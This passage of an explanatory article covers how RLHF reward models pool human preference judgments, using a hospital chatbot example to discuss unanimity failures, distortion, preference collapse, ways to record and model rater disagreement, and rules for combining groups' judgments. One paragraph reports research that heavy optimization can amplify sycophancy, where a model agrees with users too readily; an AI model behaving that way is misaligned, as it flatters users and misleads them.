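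The raters were simulated, however, and the researchers built the dataset to contain copies. They say the study doesn't show how common the problem is in practice, and that real answers to "Describe Paris" would probably mix the three topics more evenly.

Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, so near-copies split the weight that a single response would have had. In the example with two copies of Z, this puts X back in the lead. It would not reliably do so in the example with the clumsy sentence, because the method's guarantee assumes that people's preferences hardly change between near-identical responses. The developer also has to decide what counts as similar. Two replies about a drug dose that differ by one digit may be close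 by most measures of text similarity, even if one is dangerous.

A developer who looks only at the final scores won't notice any of this. To check for it, they can group similar responses, remove the extra copies and refit the reward model. If the ranking changes, the copies were affecting it.

### Overriding a unanimous preference

So far each response has had its own score, free to vary independently of the others. In that case, if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one always gets the higher score. A real reward model can't store a separate score for every possible response. It calculates scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response, so changing one response's score changes others.

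Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this can produce a ranking that contradicts a preference everyone shares. They study linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. In practice, the features might be the numbers a language model uses internally to represent a text. Their proof covers the Bradley–Terry penalty and a wide range of similar ones.

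Their counterexample is easier to follow with everyday labels. Suppose that replies have two features, detail and clarity. For 60% of raters, detail and clarity are equally valuable. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about clarity. They compare three replies:

| Reply | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks the three replies long, medium, short, and the minority ranks them in reverse order. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts the medium reply exactly halfway between the other two. A linear model can do that only by giving detail a positive weight, about 0.27, and clarity a weight of zero.

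Suppose we now add a near-copy of each reply. The copy of the short reply has slightly less detail (−0.01) and slightly more clarity (+0.02). The majority prefers it to the original because the gain in clarity outweighs the loss of detail, and the minority prefers it because it has less detail. Every rater in the data reports preferring the copy, but the fitted weights barely change, so the model scores the copy lower than the original.

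The unanimous comparison counts in the fit but has very little influence, because the two replies are so similar that reversing their order barely changes the penalty. The comparisons between long and short replies change it much more. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. When raters disagree, large score differences add to the penalty, because every confident prediction is wrong for some rater. The fit therefore uses its limited score differences on comparisons that are common or that involve very different responses.

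A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters stay within certain limits. Better data can help in theory. If the comparisons differ in every direction equally often and by equal amounts, a linear model respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, although it can still reverse a majority.

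These proofs show that failures exist, but not how common they are. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) looked for them in real preferences, using data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. Each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements. The researchers fitted linear reward models to samples of 500 questions. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed the group's preference on 2.24% of the pairs where all five people agreed, and on 22.71% of the pairs where only a majority did.

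Only the 2.24% is clearly a failure of this kind. Free scores can also reverse a majority, as A and C showed, so some of the 22.71% may come from the Borda rule itself. The researchers fitted another linear model with a method that penalizes reversals directly, and it lowered the figures to 0.44% and 1.72%, so the features weren't the main obstacle. The models were much simpler than large developers' reward models, whose training usually adjusts the features as well as the weights.

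Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that the problem matters most when an AI applies a few written principles. Three principles often rank two replies the same way, which a hundred raters rarely do. If each principle counts as a voter, a reply could get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

To find such cases, a developer can list the pairs on which every rater or principle agreed and check whether the reward model reverses any of them. This requires several judgments of the same pair. If only one person judges each pair, as is common when a model writes new responses for every comparison, the developer can't tell whether other raters would have agreed.

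### Strong preferences that look like weak ones

Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each person. If one patient slightly prefers a shorter reply and another patient's life depends on a warning in the longer one, each contributes one choice.

If people always picked the reply that benefits them more, the data would contain no information at all about the size of the benefit. In practice people waver, and they waver more when the difference is small. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by giving each person their own Bradley–Terry formula:

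P(a person prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(u(y) − u(z))))

Here u is that person's benefit from a response, between 0 and 1, and η (eta) measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. With η = 10, a person picks the better response 73% of the time when the difference in benefit is 0.1, and almost always when it is 1. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the β that sets the price of drifting.)

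They then construct a case in which the information disappears. Suppose one reply contains a warning that matters only to people with a rare condition, who are 4.8% of users. These users get a benefit of 1 from that reply and 0 from any other. Everyone else gets 0 from the warning and 0.01 from each of the other replies. With η = 10, people with the condition almost always choose the warning and everyone else chooses it 47.5% of the time, so it wins 50% of its comparisons overall.

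Every other reply also wins 50% of its comparisons, so the data look like coin tosses, and a developer would probably conclude that users don't care which reply they get. Yet the reply with the warning has an average benefit of 0.048, about five times that of any other. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can identify it as the most beneficial, however many people take part.

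Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result for just two raters and two responses. If benefits have no upper limit, the scores a method learns from unlimited comparisons can be arbitrarily far from the raters' true average.

### How much benefit pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the best average benefit that any policy could achieve by the average benefit that the trained policy delivers. Distortion is the largest value this ratio could take for any population. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. In the hospital example, B has the highest average benefit, 0.545, and D delivers 0.5. The ratio is 1.09, so choosing D loses little on this measure.

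When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

L = (η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η, L is about η/2. A pooled reward can do worse. If the developer trains the model to give only the highest-scoring response, the distortion is at most L², and for large η it can reach at least about η. With η = 1, L is 1.08 and L² is 1.17, so pooling can't do much harm. With η = 10, L is 5 and L² is 25.

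The loss grows as people choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about how strong their preferences are. When η is small, someone with a weak preference often picks the response they like less, so the win rates partly reflect strength of preference. As η grows, that person chooses almost as consistently as someone with a strong preference, and it becomes hard to tell their choices apart.

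These limits apply when training can move the model as far as the developer wants. Real training penalizes drifting from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues show that the worst case then becomes much worse, growing exponentially with η. Their example has three responses, and the details below use η = 10:

- Nearly everyone gets a benefit of 1 from response c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b.
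- A tiny minority, say 0.03% of people, gets 1 from b and nothing from a or c.
- In the comparison data, c appears about 22,000 times as often as a or b.
- The starting model gives a and b equally often and almost never gives c.

Both a and b lose nearly all their comparisons with c, but b loses slightly fewer because of the minority. Since almost all the data involve c, b gets a higher score than a. Response c scores highest, but the model almost never gives it, and the penalty keeps the model from moving far toward such a response. Training therefore pushes the model from a to b, even though the average benefit of a is over 300 times that of b.

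In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that this result gives too bleak a picture of RLHF. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analyze a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting model gives. When the two match, the distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Otherwise, it also grows with the logarithm of the size of the mismatch, so the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

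The reply is convincing about the exponential case, since few developers would collect 22,000 comparisons involving a response their model never gives. But mismatches can arise, for example when a developer reuses comparisons of an older model's responses. A developer can check for this by measuring how often the current model would produce the responses in the data, and can reduce the problem by collecting comparisons of the current model's own responses. Doing so would not bring back the rare warning, because that loss comes from the comparisons themselves.

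These bounds are all worst-case theorems. Measuring a real model's distortion requires knowing how much each person benefits from each response, which can't be learned from the comparisons. The developer might learn of a loss only later, through complaints or harm concentrated in one group.

### From a narrow lead to near-certainty

How far D's lead in score carries over into the chatbot's behavior depends on β, the price of drifting. If the hospital's chatbot starts out giving all four replies equally often, the standard pipeline gives these results:

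| | A | B | C | D | Chance that a random overseer would sign off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| β = 1 | 20% | 28% | 13% | 39% | 21% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 4% | under 0.01% | 96% | 1.4% |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen overseer would sign off on a randomly chosen reply. Training on the overseers' own judgments lowers that chance from 25% to 1.4%. The reward model contained the compromise from the start, but the chatbot still often gives replies that some group would accept when β = 1, and almost never does when β = 0.1.

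This narrowing is called preference collapse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats it as the extreme form of a bias caused by the penalty for drifting, which pulls the model toward the starting model's behavior whatever the raters think. In the earlier example of 73 choices against 27, training with β = 1 matched the raters' split only because the starting model gave both replies equally often. If the starting model had given the preferred reply 90% of the time, training would have raised this to 96%. So even with a perfect reward model and a cautious developer, the reply that 27% of raters chose can appear only 4% of the time. The paper proposes a different penalty, meant to make the model's replies match the raters' preferences, and tests it on fine-tuned language models.

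The evidence from trained models is stronger here than for distortion. Halpern and colleagues cite several studies finding that majority views grow stronger and responses become less varied after fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites work showing that models can predict the majority's preferences well while systematically getting the minority's wrong. In its example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. A model trained on the pooled data will tend to be direct with everyone, including the 40% who wanted caveats.

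Less variety isn't always bad. If the minority has picked a wrong dose, the chatbot should give the correct one every time, but the developer can't tell from the pooled score when the minority is wrong.

Further training can also amplify a bias that the raters share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that stronger optimization can amplify a model's tendency to agree with users too readily, but only if that tendency is already in the reward. It gets there if raters favor replies that affirm the user's view. Under weak optimization, the effect depends on whether agreeable replies score higher on average, but under strong optimization the few replies with the highest scores matter most, so a handful of oddly scored replies can even reverse the direction of the change. A developer who checks only average scores could therefore miss what the model will do after heavy training.

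A developer can check for collapse directly by sampling many replies to the same prompt before and after training and comparing how often each kind appears. If the raters were split 60 to 40 and the model's replies are split 99 to 1, the difference came from training. Raising β would restore some variety, but it wouldn't match replies to the people they suit. In the hospital example with β = 1, a patient gets the fluent explanation only a fifth of the time, and an auditor gets it just as often.

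## Collecting judgments and fitting reward models that keep disagreement

Training can't recover information that the developer never collected, so a developer who wants to keep disagreement has to start with the form that overseers fill in.

### What to record

For the hospital's chatbot, one judgment might produce this record:

| Field | Example | What it helps the developer tell apart |
|---|---|---|
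| Rater code | Rater 218 | One person wavering, and two people in conflict |
| Role | Clinician | Groups with standing on different questions |
| Question | Is the reply medically correct? | A wrong dose and a cold tone |
| Choice and strength | Second reply, much better | Strong and weak preferences |
| Acceptability | Second reply acceptable, first not | Two good replies and two bad ones |
| "No preference" option | Offered, not used | A real choice and a forced guess |
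| Reason | "The first gives no maximum dose" | An oversight and a different standard |

The role someone judges from can vary between judgments as well as between people. A doctor may judge one reply as a clinician and another as an ordinary user. The survey by Smith and colleagues suggested that people apply their professional standards only when the task calls for them.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues notes that the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strong their preference is, and recording it takes no effort from the rater. A quick choice is often an easy one, but a rater may be slow only because of an interruption. The survey also reports that asking people to pick the best of three replies can, under suitable conditions, reveal far more about their preferences than asking them to compare two.

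Filling in every field for every judgment would be slow, so a developer could use a short form for most judgments and the full form for a random sample, which would show how much the short form misses.

### Split or indifferent

If 100 people each compare two replies once and split evenly, they may all be wavering or they may form two firm camps, as with the raters behind the earlier 73–27 split. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) describe a third possibility, that nobody has a preference and people pick at random because the form requires an answer. The developer should average out the noise if people waver, consider serving the camps differently if there are camps, and ask a better question if nobody has a preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis of anonymous single choices can distinguish these three populations, however many people take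 part.

Asking the same people again distinguishes waverers from camps. A waverer changes their answer half the time, while a member of a firm camp never does. In general,

lasting disagreement = D_different − D_same

where D_different is the chance that two random people choose different replies, and D_same is the chance that one person chooses differently on two occasions. Take the earlier example of 73 choices against 27. Two random people disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). If individuals also contradict themselves 39% of the time, there are no camps. If they never do, all of the disagreement is lasting. If they do so 15% of the time, lasting differences account for 24 of the 39 percentage points, or about 60% of the disagreement.

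Both people who waver and people with no preference may change their answers when asked again, so the developer can't tell them apart without something like a "no preference" button. The formula also assumes that a person's two answers are related only through that person's lasting views. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, and the developer would then mistake it for a firm view. Waiting a few weeks before asking again and swapping the order of the replies should reduce this problem.

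Diagnosing a single pair of replies takes a lot of data. Under Saravanan and colleagues' formulas, guaranteeing the right diagnosis with 95% confidence requires about 15,300 single choices and 3,800 repeats when the true values lie 0.2 from the cutoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are conservative. In the paper's simulations, 512 single choices, with at most 64 repeats and 64 judgments that allowed "no preference", were enough to identify all three cases reliably. A hospital would still do better to estimate lasting disagreement for a whole type of question, such as replies about side effects, than for each pair.

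### When two comparisons per person are enough

A developer may not need to repeat the same question. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how tastes are distributed across the population if each person's benefit is modeled as a weighted sum of a reply's features and some mild conditions hold.

Suppose people choose between a detailed reply and a brief one, first about a headache and then about a rash. If the population is evenly split between people who prefer detail and people who prefer brevity, most will choose the same style both times. If everyone is indifferent, only about half will. A single choice per person can't distinguish these populations, because each style would get 50% of the choices in both. Two choices can distinguish them only if the developer has identified the features that matter and people's preferences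 carry over from headaches to rashes.

Two comparisons per person may not be enough without assumptions about how one person's preferences relate to another's. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) makes no such assumptions and studies how often each person must compare the same pair before a developer can rank options by average benefit.

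The rare warning from the previous section shows why two comparisons per person can be too few. The warning mattered greatly to 4.8% of users, and everyone else slightly preferred another reply, so each reply won half of the comparisons. If everyone compares the two replies twice, each time independently, about 26% choose the warning both times and about 26% choose the other reply both times, so the replies are still tied. With three comparisons each, 15.0% choose the warning every time and 13.8% choose the other reply every time. The tie breaks because users with the condition almost always choose the warning, while other users choose less consistently.

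The smaller the difference in average benefit, the more repeats a developer needs. Aiyer and Shao prove that with the best possible methods, this number grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the difference, so halving the difference adds only a fixed number of repeats. An obvious method, which estimates each person's preference within its known limits and averages the estimates, can need four times as many. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random, so a few people answer many times but the average number of repeats stays constant however small the difference is.

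### Error or a real difference

Consistent answers still don't show that a disagreement is about values, because a rater who misunderstands the instructions will misunderstand them again next week. Comparing groups can help, because a difference between doctors and patients is more likely to have a reason than a difference between two people chosen at random.

If a share p of one group and a share q of another choose the same reply, then

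disagreement between the groups − average disagreement within them = (p − q)²

Suppose 80% of doctors and 40% of patients prefer a reply that urges a visit to the emergency room. Two doctors chosen at random would disagree 32% of the time, two patients 48%, and a doctor and a patient 56%. The doctor-patient rate is only 16 points above the within-group average of 40%, which is the square of the gap between the groups (0.4² = 0.16). So even when two groups' opinions differ by 40 points, most of the disagreement can still be within the groups. A developer who recorded only each group's majority preference would lose that within-group disagreement.

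Raters' reasons can help separate mistakes from different standards. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In the test set, 42.6% of the posts that raters disagreed on had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so all three raters saw something wrong with the post but disagreed about how bad it was.

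On these posts, raters who chose different labels often highlighted the same words. In 58.2% of such pairs, both raters highlighted at least half of the words that either one highlighted. This is hard to explain if one of them wasn't reading, but it fits the idea that they saw the same insult and had different thresholds for hate. Overseers who agree on the evidence can likewise have different thresholds for sign-off.

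Three raters per post are too few to settle the matter, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every post had one right label and each rater independently got a fifth of them wrong, choosing evenly between the two wrong labels. Raters would then disagree on just under 49% of posts, compared with 48.7% of the actual training posts. Carelessness alone could therefore produce as much disagreement as the dataset contains, though it would not obviously explain the shared highlights. Having some raters relabel the same posts would be more informative than another analysis of the existing labels.

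The researchers also trained three classifiers: one on majority labels, one on the share of raters who chose each label, and one with a separate output for each of 106 frequent raters. The separate outputs did not improve accuracy on contested posts (54.5%, against 57.9% for the majority-label model). But when the majority-label model was wrong about posts on the border between hate and offense, it was more confident (71% against 50%). The model with separate outputs still pooled the raters' views, because it averaged its outputs before answering.

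### Several acceptable answers

Some apparent conflicts exist only because the rating form requires a single winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI-written responses to prompts based on local online discussions. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

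Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. If raters must pick one date and pick differently, the developer will see a dispute between people who might have accepted both.

The method of counting also changed which responses looked popular. The response in the third position was the most accepted on 14 prompts, compared with 57 for the one in the first position. But a majority accepted the third response on 73 prompts and the first on 79.

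Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 79% therefore doesn't show that Malaysian culture, or any other source of disagreement, made several responses valid. It does show that people often accept more than one response when the form lets them. For a developer who needs overseers' sign-off, which responses they accept matters more than which they like best, because two groups with different favorites may both accept the same response.

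### What happens when training keeps every rating

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping disagreement changes a trained model. The 1,095 participants, from the US and Germany, each rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response.

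Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but that figure includes any difference in ratings, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did.

The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and trains on comparisons directly. They prepared the data in five ways and measured how much less toxic the models became:

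| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Requiring unanimity did worst, at least partly because it discarded most of the data.

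Averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping all of them. An average doesn't record who disagreed, but if two people find a response harmless and a third finds it very toxic, the third rating still affects the average. Majority vote discards it. The benefit may therefore have come from keeping the degree of concern, and the study doesn't show that a model needs data on which individual was concerned.

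Finer rating scales also helped. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 22% more than binary ratings (0.198), and three-point ratings reduced it by 0.225. The binary version left out neutral ratings, so part of the gap may come from it having less data.

Training on one group's ratings had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Agreement within these groups was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns an average of ratings from women who often disagree.

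The study is a narrow test. The researchers chose prompts about gender from collections designed to provoke biased or harmful output, and a small model without safety training wrote the responses. People may disagree less about ordinary requests. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Its scores measure toxicity by a single standard, so they don't measure whether the people who were outvoted would prefer the new models.

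### Four ways to store disagreement

A developer with richer data needs a reward model that can represent it. In the hospital example, patients (45% of overseers) prefer reply A, the fluent explanation, and everyone else prefers reply D, which does a little of everything.

| Reward model | What it can store about A and D |
|---|---|
| Pooled reward | D scores 0.20 higher |
| Distribution over scores | A averages 0.45 with a spread of 0.50; D averages 0.50 with no spread |
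| One reward per group | Patients: A 1, D 0.5. Clinicians and auditors: A 0, D 0.5 |
| Ensemble | A model with 45% of the weight prefers A; a model with 55% prefers D |
| Personal weights | How much each person values explanation, where A leads, and evidence, where D leads |

The pooled figure comes from fitting only this pair. The developer can't estimate the benefits in the table from choices alone, because patients always choose A over D, which would fit a gap of any size between them. The developer also needs ratings on a common scale.

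### Distributions over scores

A distributional reward model gives each response an average score and a spread. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Siththaranjan and colleagues' 2024 work on distributional preference learning is an early example. The usual version assumes that people's scores for a response follow a bell curve:

P(y ≻ y′) = Φ((r − r′) / √(s² + s′²))

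Here r and s are the average and spread for response y, r′ and s′ are those for y′, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The formula predicts that 54% of overseers prefer D to A, close to the true 55%.

Comparisons alone can't determine the spreads. If every average and every spread doubles, each probability stays the same. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether it clears a lower threshold and a higher one. Call them "passable", set at 0, and "good", set at 1. The share of people who say yes to each fixes both unknowns:

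s = 1 / (z₁ − z₂) and r = s · z₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that have those shares below them. If 84% call a reply passable and 50% call it good, its average is 1 and its spread is 1. If 60% call it passable and 50% call it good, its average is still 1 but its spread is about 4, because people who don't think it good mostly think it terrible.

Fang and colleagues' method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with frequent disagreement, both at modeling preferences and in later training. The labels came from other reward models and AI judges. A developer could ask overseers for labels instead, and these would come close to recording the overseers' sign-off.

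The bell curve describes firm camps poorly. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, the same 45% of overseers consider reply A both passable and good, so the two shares are equal and the formula for the spread divides by zero. Even when the formula works, it doesn't record which overseers are at which end. The model would store the same numbers for two replies whether the same people loved both or different people loved each.

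### One reward per group

The simplest way to record who disagrees is to fit a separate Bradley–Terry model for each group. The formula is the same as for a pooled reward, except that each group g has its own scores, r_g(x, y).

The developer needs to know each rater's group and collect enough comparisons from every group. The groups can be roles, demographic categories or clusters of people who tend to choose alike. To find such clusters, the developer needs several choices from each person and a record of which choices came from the same person.

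This approach suits the hospital example because everyone in a group has the same preferences, but real groups are less uniform. Each group's model pools its members' judgments, so every problem with a pooled reward can reappear inside the group. If some patients want reassurance and others want numbers, averaging their judgments would hide that difference. Smaller groups reduce this problem but leave less data for each one.

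### Ensembles matched to vote shares

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid groups altogether. They fit several reward models and give each a weight, so that the models' combined votes match the raters':

predicted share for y over y′ = total weight of the reward models that score y higher

The goal is a pairwise calibrated ensemble, meaning one that keeps the average squared difference between predicted and actual shares small. The developer needs several raters for each pair but doesn't need to know who they are.

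Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore add reward models one at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining errors, and they readjust the weights after each addition. They also prove that the number of models needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of raters, and that the developer can drop models that represent extreme views without losing much accuracy.

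On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that gives its preferred response 100% of the vote. This is a weak baseline, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a share such as 55%. But it does resemble a heavily trained chatbot, which gives the top-scoring reply almost every time.

An ensemble can match the vote share on every pair of replies and still misrepresent the raters. Suppose half of the raters rank three replies X, Y, Z, and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody puts Y first. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair also splits 50–50, but a third of raters put Y first. An ensemble fitted to the first population might therefore contain a reward model that puts Y first, although no rater does. Halpern and colleagues say that avoiding this would require richer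 questions, such as asking people to rank several replies.

### Personal weights on shared components

Training a full reward model for each person would take far more data than most people provide. Freedman's system, which lets a jury of personal reward models vote, relies on a cheaper method. Everyone shares a few component scores, and each person n has their own weights on them:

r_n(x, y) = w_n1 · v_1(x, y) + … + w_nK · v_K(x, y)

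Here v_1 to v_K are the shared components and w_n1 to w_nK are the person's weights. Training fits both together, using comparisons labeled with each rater's code. To add someone later, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only that person's weights. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough.

Two components, explanation and evidence, would be enough for replies A and D. A scores 1 on explanation and 0 on evidence, and D scores 0.5 on both. A typical patient weights only explanation and prefers A, while a clinician weights only evidence and prefers D. A patient who used to be a nurse might weight the two equally and be indifferent. A model with one reward per group would treat the former nurse like any other patient.

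In practice, the components don't come with labels like "explanation", and the developer may not be able to tell what they mean. Some versions, though not Freedman's, also forbid negative weights, so they couldn't represent someone who dislikes detail. A larger risk is that a person's reason isn't among the components. If nobody in the original data cared about the right to contest a decision, the model will be fitted to a newcomer's choices using whatever components it has, and the developer may not notice.

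### Why rater identity matters

Three of these four approaches work better when the developer can link judgments by the same person, and some goals are impossible without those links. As in the rare warning example, a developer may be unable to tell from anonymous comparisons which reply has the highest average benefit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem isn't limited to the Bradley–Terry formula.

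Suppose two types of user are equally common. For the first, reply y is better than y′ by 3 points, and for the second it is worse by 1 point. On average, y is better by 1 point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first type chooses y 95% of the time and the second 27%, so y wins 61% of the anonymous comparisons. A pooled fit estimates a gap of 0.45 points from that 61%, less than half the true average.

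If both types judge every pair, the developer can recover the average from the cases in which they agree. Both choose y 25.6% of the time and both choose y′ 3.5% of the time, a ratio of about 7.4 to 1. This ratio is the product of the two types' odds of choosing y over y′, so its natural logarithm, about 2, is the sum of their point differences, 3 and −1. Half of that sum is the true average of 1.

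Unfortunately, it discards the other 71% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to reliably find the policy with the best average score. With ten evenly divided types, only about 1 pair in 500 would be unanimous. They suggest instead fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but requires the developer to train and store more models.

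If each judgment is linked to just one other by the same person, the developer can estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct the pooled fit. In simulations, a stronger correction than the theory recommends worked better.

### The costs of keeping identities

Most people provide very little data. Aiyer and Shao cite an early dataset from Arena, a website where users compare AI models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes each, compared with ten comparisons per person in the work that Freedman cites. A developer with a fixed budget may learn more about disagreement from 1,000 people who answer 20 questions each than from 20,000 people who answer one. However, the smaller group is more likely to miss rare views.

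Demographic information is a weak basis for filling the gaps, since a new user may not share the preferences of others of the same age and gender. Agreement was low within Ali and colleagues' groups, and in the earlier surveys such characteristics explained little of what people value in AI. Demographic information is still useful for checking whether a model fails one group more than another.

Linked records also create a privacy problem. The hospital can link each person's judgments with a code instead of a name, but the code may not hide who the person is. If the hospital has only three auditors, an auditor's role and a few written reasons could identify them to anyone who works there. An auditor who expects managers to read the record may criticize the chatbot less. The hospital could store the key to the codes separately, limit who sees the written reasons and delete the links once it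 has fitted the models.

Even this may not be enough for very small groups. An ensemble needs only the vote shares, so the hospital could count the votes without ever storing the codes. It would then know that some overseers objected to a reply, but not whether they were the auditors.

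## Choosing a rule to combine overseers' judgments

A reward model can represent overseers' disagreements without resolving them. The hospital is training one chatbot, so it still needs a rule for combining several groups' judgments into one behavior. Reasonable rules can lead to different replies even when everyone agrees on the facts.

The four replies to the patient whose new drug causes dizziness show how. Suppose the hospital knows, from ratings on a common scale, how much each reply benefits each group. As before, overseers sign off on a reply only if it benefits them by at least 0.6.

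| Reply | Patients (45%) | Clinicians (35%) | Auditors (20%) | Sign-offs | Average benefit | Lowest benefit | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fluent explanation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 45% | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| B: tested error rate | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 35% | 0.545 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| C: certified protocol | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 20% | 0.305 | 0 | 0 |
| D: a bit of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

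### What each rule picks

The simplest rule is to count sign-offs, which picks A, with 45%. This rule suits a system that people will either use or refuse, and it doesn't require measuring benefits. But it doesn't account for how the other 55% fare, and A gives them nothing. The result also depends heavily on the thresholds, since D would win if they were 0.5.

Maximizing the average benefit picks B:

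0.45 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.545

People who wanted to maximize their expected benefit, without knowing which overseer they would be, would choose B. But B gives 65% of overseers a benefit of only 0.3 so that clinicians can get 1. The hospital can defend this tradeoff only if a point of benefit means the same for a clinician as for a patient. B's lead is also small. If its true benefit to clinicians were 0.85, its average would drop to 0.49 and D would have the highest average.

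Developers face a similar problem when they combine several kinds of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on three reward models at once. One predicts whether users will react to a reply with "love", one learns from expert annotators' comparisons, and one penalizes harmful replies. If a developer simply adds such scores, a high enough "love" score can outweigh the safety penalty.

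A veto prevents that kind of trade. One group can rule out replies on a question where it has standing, and the developer applies another rule to the rest. If the hospital's auditors can veto any reply they wouldn't approve, only C remains. A veto is most useful when its holders can see a danger that others miss, because no majority can outvote them. Here, though, the auditors reject A, B and D only because those replies lack the evidence auditors like, and C has the lowest average benefit of the four. A veto limited to dangerous advice would treat all four replies alike, since they give the same advice.

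The maximin rule picks the reply whose worst-off group does best. Here that is D, which gives every group 0.5. The rule protects a small group, such as the auditors (20%), as much as a large one, such as the patients (45%). But it also gives the worst-off group absolute priority, so it would still pick D over a reply that gave patients 0.49 and everyone else 1.

Multiplying the groups' benefits is less extreme. The rule raises each group's benefit to the power of its share of overseers, then multiplies the results:

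benefit to patients^0.45 × benefit to clinicians^0.35 × benefit to auditors^0.20

D scores 0.50 and B scores 0.46. One advantage of this rule is that the groups don't need to use the same units. If patients reported every benefit as ten times larger, all the products would grow by the same factor and the ranking wouldn't change. However, a zero from any group makes a reply's product zero, as happens with A and C, so a group could in effect veto replies by reporting zeros. The rule also slightly favors a mix of D and B over D alone. If the hospital counts each group's average benefit over many replies, giving D 77.5% of the time and B the rest raises the product from 0.500 to 0.505.

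The maximal lottery relies only on head-to-head votes. It is the reply, or random mix of replies, that no alternative would beat on average. A majority prefers D to each of the others, so the lottery always picks D. The hospital doesn't have to measure benefits, but the rule ignores how much people care, so a reply that 51% slightly prefer will beat one that the other 49% badly need.

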